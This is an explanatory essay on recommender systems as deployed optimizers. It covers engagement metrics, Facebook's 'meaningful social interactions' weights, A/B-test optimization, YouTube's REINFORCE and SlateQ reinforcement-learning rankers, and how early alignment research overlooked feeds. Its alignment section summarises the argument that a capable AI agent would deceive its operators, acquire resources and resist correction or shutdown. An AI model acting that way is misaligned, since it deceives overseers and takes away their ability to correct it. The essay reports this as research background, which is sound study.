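# Recommender systems as deployed optimizers that early AI alignment and regulation passed over

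## Recommender systems, alignment and regulation before 2020

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, from a large collection for a particular user. During the 2010s, the largest internet companies came to rely on these systems to fill the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and the opening screen of Netflix. In the same decade, a small research field called AI alignment formed to study how to make AI systems pursue what the people they should serve want or value. Its researchers wrote mainly about future machines that might resist shutdown and seldom about recommender systems, which already selected what more than a billion people saw each day. Legislators also wrote few rules before 2020 that explicitly mentioned recommender systems.

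### What a feed optimizes

Unlike a search engine, a recommender system can work without a query, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out. Recommender systems are older than social media. According to *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's report on a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff, one of the earliest was GroupLens, built in the 1990s for the Usenet discussion forums. It asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Most people would not rate everything they read, so designers began to use other user behavior, at first clicks and purchases and later comments and watch time.

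Recorded behaviour of this kind, used as a measure of success, is called engagement. Stray and colleagues define it more carefully, as user behaviour that occurs during normal use of a platform and is "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. The qualification "thought to" matters because a click can be poor evidence that somebody wanted something.

YouTube's recommender picks videos in two stages, according to Quartz's *YouTube’s recommendations drive 70% of what we watch*, which draws on a 2016 paper by Google engineers. The first stage, called the candidate generator, narrows millions of videos to a few hundred that might interest the viewer. The second stage scores those few hundred and shows the viewer the ones with the highest scores.

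Suppose the system is ranking two of the candidate videos. The first has a thumbnail that suggests match footage, but the video is of a fan talking in his bedroom. The system predicts a 20% chance of a click, and one minute of viewing if the user clicks. The second is real footage with a dull thumbnail, and the system predicts a 10% chance of a click, followed by twelve minutes of viewing. Ranking by expected clicks puts the fan's video first, by two to one, while ranking by expected watch time puts the footage first, by 1.2 minutes to 0.2. The order changes even though the predictions stay the same, because the system has a different objective, which is the quantity that engineers train or tune it to raise.

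YouTube made roughly this change in 2012, when it added watch time to its signals. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post by the company, explains why with a similar story about a frustrated Wimbledon fan. Views fell by 20% immediately, but YouTube accepted the fall because it thought watch time tracked value to the viewer better than clicks did. Watch time had a milder form of the same weakness, because people stay up late watching things they regret, so YouTube later added surveys.

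An optimizer is a system or process that selects options by how well they score on an objective. The term applies to a feed in two easily confused senses. The ranking software is an optimizer in a narrow sense because it sorts videos by score. The company is one in a wider sense because its engineers try out changes, measure the effect on engagement and keep what works. Vendrov and Nixon used the wider sense in their 2019 essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* when they described "thousands of engineers" and a large share of the world's computing power at work on raising such metrics. Much of the later disagreement depends on which sense a writer means, since a claim can be true of the company and false of the software.

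Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way of training the software. The system takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. In the usual formulation it maximizes a discounted sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after that, and γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With γ at 0 only the immediate result counts, and the system is myopic. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than the first still counts for about a third of its face value. How far ahead the rewards reach is the reward horizon. On a feed the difference is concrete: a myopic system picks the video this viewer will watch longest now, while a system with a long horizon could also learn to favour the first episode of a series that brings the viewer back for weeks.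 YouTube had put RL into part of its recommender by 2019. Most feeds had not gone that far, and even after the 2020 workshop Partnership on AI could write that almost all recommenders in production scored items one at a time.

### How much people used them

The best figures for the period come from the companies. In *You know what’s cool?*, Goodrow (2017), YouTube's vice-president of engineering, announced in February 2017 that people were watching a billion hours of its videos every day. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by MacRumors (2017), reported that viewing had grown tenfold since 2012 and attributed the growth to Google's "aggressive embrace of artificial intelligence to recommend videos." Smartphones spread over the same years, so recommendation is unlikely to explain all of the growth. At the CES trade show in January 2018, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that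 70% of viewing time came from recommendations and that they kept mobile users watching for an average of more than an hour at a stretch. Quartz does not say how YouTube decided that a view was "recommended", so the figure may include videos that started automatically. Taken at face value, the two figures imply some 700 million hours of recommended viewing a day.

Facebook (2018) told investors on 31 January 2018 that changes it made in the previous quarter, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) reported that Zuckerberg put the cut at about 5% of all time spent. Facebook did not announce a daily total, but dividing the first figure by the second gives about a billion hours a day, or a little over 40 minutes for each of the site's 1.4 billion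 daily users.

Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, described the revamp as one that put posts from friends and family ahead of viral content and posts from large publishers. According to Facebook, this one company's decision about what its ranking should favour reduced the time people spent on the site by 50 million hours a day within a quarter. Facebook had an interest in presenting the drop as a sacrifice for its users' well-being, and nobody outside could check the number, but it is still the company's own account of how much the choice of objective could do.

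Vendrov and Nixon added Netflix's 140 million hours a day in 2017 and estimated a total of 2.4 billion hours a day for the three services, equivalent to 100 million people watching around the clock. Their listed figures add up to a little over 2.1 billion, and they conceded that recommenders did not account for all of that time, but the estimate holds as an order of magnitude.

### What alignment meant from 2014 to 2019

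In December 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a research agenda that did much to establish the vocabulary of AI alignment. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the agenda, which was about superintelligent machines, under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". In the same agenda, later renamed *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

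Soares and Fallenstein argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable agent would by default have reason to acquire resources that people are using, to deceive its operators, and to resist attempts to change or debug it. From this they drew three research problems: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make. All three are about agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach a goal. Soares and Fallenstein also acknowledged that such machines were probably decades away, and used part of the agenda to defend starting early.

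Over the next few years, the definition of alignment broadened. Taylor et al. (2016) wrote about advanced machine-learning systems and how to limit the damage when an objective function captures human interests imperfectly. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, dropped superintelligence from the definition. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, they asked how to create agents that behave as their user intends. In their set-up, an agent receives an observation after each action and follows a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next action based on the history so far.

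That set-up can describe a feed, with showing a video as the action and the click or the scroll past as the observation. But two other features of the paper point away from feeds. Leike and colleagues confined themselves to one agent serving one user and left aside whose preferences should count, whereas a feed has to serve viewers, video makers, advertisers and the company at once. They also used a recommendation task as their example of an easy case when listing what makes alignment hard. Choosing music for someone offers fewer chances to do damage than cleaning a room.

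The alignment field was small. Besides MIRI and DeepMind, it had people at OpenAI, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that the world spent about $10 million a year on alignment, a figure that Vendrov and Nixon used in their calculations. Facebook reported spending $7.75 billion on research and development that year.

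Two of the field's concepts matter most for recommender systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) introduced corrigibility, defining a corrigible AI system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the incentives to resist that a rational agent would normally have. Value learning means inferring what people want from evidence, instead of giving the system a fixed objective. Both concepts are agent-centric, meaning that their definitions presuppose a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. Neither was developed enough for a regulator to use in 2019. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still reported little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible since researchers first set out what a solution would need.

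### How a law attaches a duty to a thing

The regulated object is the thing, activity or actor to which a rule attaches a legal duty. American drug law is a clear example. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 defines a drug to include any article intended for use in diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease. As amended, it forbids anyone to put a new drug on the interstate market until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, and since 1962 the applicant has had to show that the drug is effective as well as safe. The drug is the regulated object, selling it triggers the duty to get approval, and the company that wants to sell it bears that duty.

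The definition depends on intended use, so the same compound can be a drug or an industrial chemical, and the claims on the label may determine which. An official can therefore decide whether the Act applies without knowing how the compound acts on the body. For some approved drugs, nobody knew that for decades.

An agent-centric duty would be harder to write. If a statute had required a recommender system to be corrigible, the company could easily have borne that duty. But a court would have had to decide what counts as the system, since the ranking model, the data and the engineers all shape the result, and what it would mean for such a system to resist correction.

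### Two questions and a disputed premise

Two questions remain about the years before 2020. The first is whether lawmakers could have applied agent-centric concepts such as corrigibility and value learning to recommender systems. The second is why, with a few exceptions, neither alignment researchers nor regulators described the systems in those terms. The answers are related, because if the concepts did not fit, there is little need to explain why so few people used them.

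One objection is that recommenders were not agents. A model that predicts how long someone will watch each video, followed by a sort, does not plan or optimize for later outcomes, and most production systems worked this way. The objection is less decisive under the formal definition that Leike and colleagues used, which counts any rule that turns a history into a next action as a policy, however short-sighted. It has more force against concerns about corrigibility, because the argument for expecting resistance to shutdown assumes a system that can take account of its own future, and a ranker trained only on the next click is unlikely to do that.

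Others doubt that the systems did much harm. Vendrov and Nixon opened their essay by calling the software extremely addictive and linking it to political radicalization. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but maintained that their main argument did not depend on it. Stray and colleagues found mixed evidence on teenagers' well-being, polarization and news consumption, and warned that a recommender's effect is hard to separate from that of everything else people do online. YouTube went further in 2021, citing independent research as evidence that its recommendations do not steer viewers towards extreme content. The company is an interested party, and it had begun demoting what it calls borderline content in 2019, so studies of the later system provide little evidence about the earlier one. The doubt is still reasonable,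 and it matters more for the law than for the concepts, because a feed can serve its users' wishes badly without injuring anyone in a way that a legislature would act on.

Some laws also applied to recommenders before 2020. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied to companies since May 2018, covers profiling, defined broadly enough to include predicting a person's interests and behaviour from personal data. An EU regulation of June 2019 addressed ranking more directly by requiring online marketplaces and search engines to disclose, from July 2020, the main parameters that determine it. The first regulated the handling of personal data, and the second regulated platforms' dealings with businesses.

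## How feeds ranked items by predicted engagement

In 2016 Instagram and Twitter both stopped showing posts in chronological order and began sorting them by predicted engagement. Most large platforms came to rank their feeds this way, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper based on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Companies engineered their systems differently but followed much the same sequence of steps.

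### From the stock of items to the screen

In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) described YouTube's version of the candidate generator and separate ranking model introduced above. YouTube used two models because running an accurate one on every video for every viewer would take far too long. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, points out that the candidate generator also saves time because it doesn't have to put anything in order. For training data, the YouTube engineers used viewing records, with a completed video as a positive example. They also had thumbs-up votes and survey answers, but orders of magnitude fewer.

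Facebook started from a smaller pool. Meta (formerly Facebook) says the candidates for this part of the feed are posts from a user's friends, the Pages they follow and the groups they have joined, except any flagged for breaking the site's rules.

A model then estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or keep watching each remaining item. According to Narayanan, the estimate is essentially based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Past behaviour is the most useful evidence of similarity, far more so than age or gender once a user has some history on the site. The predictions are still poor for any one person. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.

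YouTube's 2016 model ranked videos by a single quantity, expected watch time. Its 2019 successor made several predictions per video, some about engagement and some about satisfaction, such as whether the viewer would like the video and what rating they would give it. KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019) explains that engineers combined these predictions using hand-tuned weights.

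That combination is usually a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and a ranges over the possible actions. P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that the user will take action a on item i, and wₐ is the number of points the action is worth.

Suppose post A is a friend's photo of a new puppy and post B asks whether the town should ban cars from the high street. The model predicts a 0.10 probability that the user will like A and a 0.01 probability that they will comment on it. For B, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.05. If likes and comments count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A ranks first. If a comment is worth 15 likes, A scores 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25 and B scores 0.04 + 15 × 0.05 = 0.79, so B ranks first. The order flips when a comment is worth more than 1.5 likes. (Real probabilities are mostly smaller, but dividing all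 four by ten would leave the order unchanged.) The training data can show how often people comment but not how many likes a comment is worth, so someone has to decide that separately.

After scoring items, platforms apply rules that adjust the ranking. They spread the feed across posters and topics, so that a user who often likes one person's posts doesn't get a screen full of them. They also demote items that a classifier marks as probable spam or misinformation, but demotion can fail when a post's score is very high. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report on leaked Facebook documents, describes a rule that halved the score of a suspect post. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, which was high enough to rank first even after being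 halved.

The app then displays the list and logs what the user does with each item, including scrolling past it. These logs become training data for later versions of the model. They are hard to learn from because people pay more attention to items near the top, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the sixth. The logs also contain no reactions to items that the previous version never showed.

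### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook began revamping its feed to put friends and family first, and Mark Zuckerberg told product managers to help people interact with each other rather than find relevant content. The stated motive was users' well-being, but *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, also found a commercial one. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

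Facebook called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and gave each kind of interaction a number of points. The team had a little over a month to decide the point values. According to a CNN report, the team surveyed tens of thousands of users and searched the company's behavioural data, but also relied on trial and error and human judgement.

Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a measure of the change's success. Narayanan, who pieced the system together from the leaked documents and Facebook's public statements, believes the feed also sorted posts by them. In his reconstruction, the software multiplied the predicted probability of each action by the points for that action, added up the results, and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the poster. Engineers added this adjustment by hand. A model trained on engagement could have learned on its own whether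 users preferred friends to brands, so Narayanan interprets the adjustment as a deliberate push against short-term engagement.

Facebook cut several of the weights in 2020:

| Interaction | Points at the 2018 launch | Points after the 2020 cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| "Angry" reaction | 5 | 0 |
| "Love" and "sad" reactions | 5 | 2 |
| Reshare | 5 without added text, up to 30 otherwise | 1.5 |
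| Substantial comment | 30 | still far above everything else |

Until 2020, even a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes.

Facebook's researchers reported problems within months. In the summer of 2018 they surveyed users repeatedly, and many said the quality of their feeds had declined. Data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new formula rewarded. In April 2019 two researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the new ranking. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, had complained in 2018 that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform." The party's and Peretti's accounts are self-reports from people with an interest in reach, and BuzzFeed had lost traffic because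 of the change. Still, the Polish party's admission was unflattering, and the researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

The "angry" reaction got the most press attention, probably more than it deserved. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the fivefold weight had applied to all the new emoji, not just anger. The totals support the objection, since users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry reactions came to about 2 billion points, against 63 billion for likes. But Facebook's 2019 research found angry reactions much more often on misinformation and low-quality political news. When the company set the "angry" reaction's weight to zero in September 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were just as active.

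Other fixes met more resistance. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Facebook removed this boost for political and health posts in the spring of 2020. The team responsible wanted to go further, and one of its leaders recorded in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In 2021 the company stopped giving political posts any credit for predicted comments and shares, as Cunningham and colleagues report.

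Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company had a team working on the problem. The Brazilian news service Canal Meio reproduced comments from a spokesman, Drew Pusateri, who said Facebook had tested several versions of the formula before launch and kept refining it.

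Facebook's experiments also suggested milder effects than its memos did. In 2018 it compared users on the new ranking with a group kept on the old one. The new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. This is better evidence than a survey trend for the direct effect of reordering someone's feed, but it is weak evidence about cases like the Polish party's. When a party becomes more negative, users on both rankings are exposed to the same negative posts, so a comparison between the two groups largely misses the harm.

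### The A/B test as a second optimizer

No step in the pipeline involves planning ahead, but platforms had to choose the scoring formula, and they did so largely by experiment. In an A/B test, a company gives a random sample of users a changed version of its software and compares their behaviour with that of users on the existing version. Covington and colleagues used offline accuracy measures while developing their models, but relied on live A/B tests for the final decision.

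Facebook partly automated the search. Its engineers Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, wrote the problem as

maximize f(x) subject to cⱼ(x) ≥ 0 for every j

where x is a list of weights and rule settings for the News Feed. The function f is the outcome that a team wants to raise, for instance a measure of meaningful interactions, and each cⱼ is another outcome that must not fall too far. Nobody can calculate f from the code, because it depends on what people do, so the engineers had to measure it.

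They began by testing 20 combinations of settings, spread across the range of possibilities, on live users and another 100 in a simulator that replayed old sessions. They then used a statistical model to estimate how untested combinations would perform and to pick 30 promising ones. After another round in the simulator, they tested 8 to 10 of these on live users and repeated the cycle. In one search over 13 settings with three constraints, 40 live tests were enough to find a combination that beat the one engineers had previously tuned by hand. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) had already reported dozens of optimizations through randomized experiments at Facebook, including one on a ranking system.

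Letham and Bakshy call each list of settings a policy, and they cite earlier work that used the same technique on "reinforcement learning-type problems". The comparison is a good one, because the firm and its software together pursue a goal even though the ranking software is myopic. Suppose one version of a feed gets slightly fewer clicks tonight but brings people back on more days over the next fortnight. The click model doesn't account for return visits, but the company keeps that version because it judges the two-week test by daily users. After many such rounds, the feed may look as though something inside it had planned for return visits, but those visits only ever affected the company's choice between versions.

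The reward horizon of this outer process is roughly the length of the test, which Cunningham and colleagues say is typically one to two weeks for a launch decision. Companies also withhold sets of new features from some users for 6 to 12 months to measure their combined effect. A longer test can reverse the result. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. When Facebook removed many quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years.

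A/B testing is a slow and noisy way to optimize. Platforms want to know which weights bring the most users back in the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues found that there is no agreed way to estimate them, because each experiment needs so many users and so much time that a company can try only a small fraction of the possibilities. People also choose what to test and can overrule the result, which makes the process less like a single machine pursuing a fixed goal. Human decisions can still serve the metric, though, as Zuckerberg's condition about MSI did.

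### Survey answers and quality scores

Strictly speaking, feeds optimized for more than engagement. Most platforms at the workshop gave substantial ranking weight to quality scores, which rate an item without regard to who is viewing it. Facebook, for example, used ratings by paid reviewers and a measure called click-gap, which drew on how much traffic a website received from elsewhere. Five of the seven platforms also surveyed users about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Only a small fraction of users see such a question, so the platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer and adds the prediction to the weighted sum as another term. YouTube was doing this by 2019.

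The predictions were weak, with one platform reporting a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Using them could still affect what people saw. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Whether this refutes the claim depends on whether the objective in question is the ranking formula's or the company's. The formula plainly included more than engagement. But the workshop's participants generally believed that many quality scores kept users coming back over the long term, so a company that cared only about retention would still have had reason to add them. Companies also had other motives, including pressure from advertisers and regulators and the ethical views of staff, and these motives are hard for outsiders to separate.

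The motives conflict when a quality signal reduces usage. Narayanan describes a case from early 2021. Facebook had asked users which posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model on their answers to demote the bad posts. The first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker one.

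## Reinforcement learning in production at YouTube and Facebook

By 2019, YouTube used reinforcement learning to select some of the candidate videos for each viewer, and Facebook used it to decide which notifications to send. Engineers at both companies trained models on what people did in the hours or weeks after the system made a choice, so the models took some account of later results. For most feeds, companies checked those results only through A/B tests.

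### YouTube's REINFORCE model

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at Google adapted REINFORCE, a general RL algorithm, to train a candidate generator for YouTube.

They treated recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices in which each choice can affect the situation at the next. The state s is the user, represented by a list of numbers that a neural network updates as the user's history grows. An action a is the recommendation of one particular video. The reward r(s, a) depends on what the user then does, such as clicking and watching, and is zero if they don't click. The policy π(a | s) gives each video a probability of being the next recommendation for a user in state s. The team wanted the policy with the highest expected total reward:

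J(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here t is the step number, and E is the average over all sequences of states and recommendations that could occur when π chooses the videos.

REINFORCE improves the policy in small steps, using recorded sessions. Suppose a user accepts a recommendation for a video on sharpening knives, watches it for 6 minutes, and then watches two more videos for 12 and 8 minutes. If a minute counts as one unit of reward and γ is 0.9, the knife video gets credit for 6 + 0.9 × 12 + 0.81 × 8, or about 23 units. A myopic system would credit it with 6. The algorithm then makes the knife video more probable for users in a similar state, with a push proportional to the credit. In symbols, the direction of the step is

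∇J(π) ≈ Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where Rₜ is the discounted reward from step t onwards, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change to the network's parameters that raises the log-probability of the chosen video fastest. The probabilities have to add up to one, so a push for one video lowers the others.

This formula assumes that the policy in training chose the videos in the log. At YouTube it mostly hadn't. The team collected data every few hours rather than continuously, and much of it came from other recommenders on the site. A video that those systems showed often would get many pushes just because it appeared in the log so often. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each term by a weight,

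π(a | s) / β(a | s)

which is the new policy's probability of choosing the video divided by the old one's. If the new policy would pick the knife video 2% of the time and the old one picked it 1% of the time, each appearance in the log counts double. β stands for a mixture of all the policies that produced the log. The team couldn't record it directly, since many of those recommenders were outside their control, so they trained another part of the network to estimate it.

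A simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points showed the effect of the weight. The old policy chose the worst item 10 times in 55 and the best item once in 55. Training without the weight settles on probabilities proportional to reward times past frequency, so the best and worst items are each chosen about 4.5% of the time. With the weight, the policy learned to choose the best item every time.

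An exact correction would also include the ratio for every later recommendation in the session, but the product of so many ratios can be enormous or close to zero. The team dropped the later ratios and capped the remaining one at e³, about 20. Without the later ratios, the later rewards in a session still come from videos that the old policies chose, so each update improves one recommendation on the assumption that the rest of the session will go much as before. No single round of training produces a multi-step plan, though repeated retraining on newer logs could build up longer sequences.

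The last piece deals with the fact that YouTube shows a page of videos rather than one. A policy trained to fill a single slot puts almost all its probability on the single best video and loses track of which video is second best. Chen and colleagues supposed that the system fills the page by drawing K times from the policy, so that a video's chance of appearing is 1 − (1 − π)^K. Differentiating this with respect to π gives an extra multiplier for each push:

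K(1 − π(a | s))^(K−1)

With K at 16, the update for a video that the policy picks 0.1% of the time is nearly 16 times as strong as before. The multiplier falls to about 1 at 17% and below 0.1 at 30%. A video picked 17% of the time already has a 95% chance of being on the page, so there is little point in raising its probability further, and other good videos can gain some instead. The derivation simplifies by assuming that a viewer interacts with at most one video per page and that each video's value doesn't depend on its neighbours.

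### What the live tests measured

The team tested the changes one after another on live users. Their main measure was the time people spent watching, which they called ViewTime.

| Change | Compared with | ViewTime | Videos viewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory data in training | Model without exploratory data | +0.07% | not given |
| Off-policy weight | Weighting by reward only | no significant change | +0.53% |
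| Top-K multiplier, K = 16 | Off-policy weight alone | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Exploration here means sampling some recommendations from the policy instead of always taking the most probable ones. Sampling alone did not significantly change ViewTime, but the team expected it to help by revealing how people react to videos they would otherwise never see. To test this, they split users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. The 90% group and one 5% group got recommendations without sampling, from a model trained on data from those two groups. The other 5% got sampled recommendations from a model trained on their own data and the 90% group's. Both models had the same amount of training data, but only the second model's data included reactions to sampled recommendations.

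The off-policy weight changed what the generator proposed much more than it changed viewing. The share of proposals from outside the previous model's top-ranked videos nearly tripled. The number of videos viewed also rose, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. That interpretation is generous, because people also go through more videos when each one disappoints them. The top-K change, by contrast, increased viewing time and slightly reduced the number of videos viewed, and the team counted that as an improvement too.

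Follow-up tests support the top-K result. Setting K to 1, which turns the multiplier off, reduced ViewTime by 0.66%, and setting K to 2 reduced it by 0.35%. A K of 32 did about as well as 16, and a K of 8 did 0.15% better. Raising the cap on the weights from e³ to e⁵, about 148, reduced ViewTime by 0.52%, probably because the model then learned too much from a few logged recommendations that happened to be followed by high rewards.

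If the 0.85% gain held across the site, it would amount to 8.5 million hours a day, based on the billion daily hours that YouTube announced in 2017.

None of these tests measured whether counting several hours of reward, instead of just the next view, made people watch more. In every test the control model and the new model used the same reward function, so the gains come from better ways of handling the data and filling the page. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also treats the results as tests of components, against a control that changed from one test to the next, and warns that the gains can't be added together.

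### One policy among several

The REINFORCE policy was one of many candidate generators at YouTube. A separate model scored and ranked the videos they proposed before any appeared on the homepage or side panel, so the policy could not decide on its own what users saw. Its long-term reward covered 4 to 10 hours, so it did not count whether a recommendation brought someone back the following week.

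Chen and colleagues refer to "multiple agents in our system" when they explain why they had to estimate β. For the REINFORCE policy, the environment consists of the ranker, the other generators and the viewer. The ranker may also have counteracted the policy's longer-term choices. A related Google paper from the same year describes the engagement estimate in YouTube's production ranker as myopic, so a video that the policy proposed for its expected value over the next five hours could lose its place to one with a better immediate prediction.

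Still, the policy was an agent in the formal sense that alignment researchers used, and training selected it for cumulative reward. The team described their aim as building RL agents that maximize each user's long-term satisfaction, although the reward recorded user activity such as clicks and viewing. It is more accurate to say that YouTube in 2019 ran several optimizers with different objectives and reward horizons, and chose between versions of them by experiment.

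### SlateQ and the ranker

The related paper *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, by Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) from Google Research and YouTube, aims to add a longer horizon to the ranker, which is closer to the viewer than any candidate generator. The method takes its name from a shorter conference version, *SLATEQ*.

The quantity of interest is long-term value, the engagement that a recommendation is expected to produce immediately and afterwards, with later engagement discounted. The obvious approach, learning a value for every possible slate (a set of videos that could fill a page), is impractical because there are too many slates. A ranker with 1,000 candidates and ten places to fill has more than 10²³ possible slates, even ignoring order. A system would never see most of them once, let alone often enough to learn their values.

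Ie and colleagues got round this with two assumptions. A viewer picks at most one video from each slate, and both the reward and the viewer's next state depend only on the video they pick. The value of a slate A for a user in state s is then an average over its items:

Q(s, A) = Σᵢ P(i | s, A) · Q̄(s, i)

P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks item i from slate A, and Q̄(s, i) is the item's long-term value if they pick it. Existing click models supply the probabilities, so the system only has to learn a value for each item. It can then combine these values to estimate the value of slates it has never shown.

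An example adapted from the paper shows why the combination of videos on a page matters. Video A has an appeal of 2 and a long-term value of 0.8. Videos B and C each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1. Choosing nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. The chance that the user picks an option is its share of the total appeal. With A and B on the page, the user picks A half the time and B a quarter of the time, so the expected value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.65. With B and C, the user picks each a third of the time, and the expected value is about 0.67. The best two-video page leaves out A, even though A would be the best single video to show, because A draws clicks away from videos that are worth more. Ie and colleagues showed how to find the best page exactly with linear programming, but in the live test they used the faster method of sorting videos by appeal times value.

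They learned the item values with SARSA, an RL method that estimates how much reward follows under the policy that produced the data. When a user clicks a video, the training target for its value is the immediate engagement plus the discounted value of the next slate the user sees. People may come back to the homepage after ten minutes or three days, so the discount depends on the time elapsed rather than the number of visits. The team counted engagement for up to N days after a visit but did not publish N.

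Ie and colleagues ran the live test on the YouTube homepage for three weeks with a small fraction of users. They replaced the prediction of immediate engagement in the ranker's scoring formula with the estimate of long-term value and kept the other predictions. The new ranker consistently produced more engagement than the production system. They published the gain only as a chart of daily values, with an axis from 0.2% to 1.2%.

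This test comes much closer than the REINFORCE tests to isolating the effect of a longer horizon, because the new ranker had the same input features and network structure as the old one and differed mainly in the time span its engagement target covered. It is also stronger evidence that the ordinary YouTube ranker was myopic in 2019, since that was the system the researchers were trying to beat. They reported an experiment but did not claim to have launched the new ranker. Engagement was both the target and the measure of success, so the test doesn't show whether viewers were better off.

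Their simulation suggests one way that looking ahead could benefit viewers. Simulated users had limited time, which satisfying items used up more slowly, and their interests shifted according to what they watched. A myopic policy got 166.3 units of engagement per session, against 159.2 for random choice, while the best long-horizon policy got 174.6 and recommended items of clearly higher quality. But the researchers had built the link between quality and session length into the simulation, and real viewers may keep watching for worse reasons than satisfaction.

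### Facebook's notifications

Facebook's documented uses of RL were mostly outside the feed. In November 2018 it released Horizon, a software platform for training RL models on the company's own logs. The paper *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the platform, with push notifications as the main case.

Facebook had previously filtered these with a weighted sum of predicted clicks and interactions, much like the score for a post in the feed. This tends to favour the wrong people. Someone who opens Facebook six times a day is quite likely to click an alert, but would have seen the post anyway. Someone who visits once a fortnight is less likely to click, yet the alert makes more difference to them. The engineers wanted to know what an alert added, so they trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each available action. There were two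 actions, to send the notification or to drop it. The model got rewards for interactions and activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification sent. The rule was to send if

sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

where the sigmoid function converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. For the frequent visitor, Q(send) is 5.1 and Q(drop) is 5.0, which gives 0.52, and the system drops the alert. For the occasional visitor the values are 2.5 and 1.0, which gives 0.82, and the alert goes out. An automatic controller adjusted the threshold so that the new policy sent about the same share of notifications as the old one.

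The model retrained every day on data from its own decisions. In a live test, it started out no better than the old system, then overtook it. Gauci and colleagues reported a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions for the types of notification that used it, but gave no percentage. When Facebook announced the release, it said that notifications had become more relevant without increasing in number.

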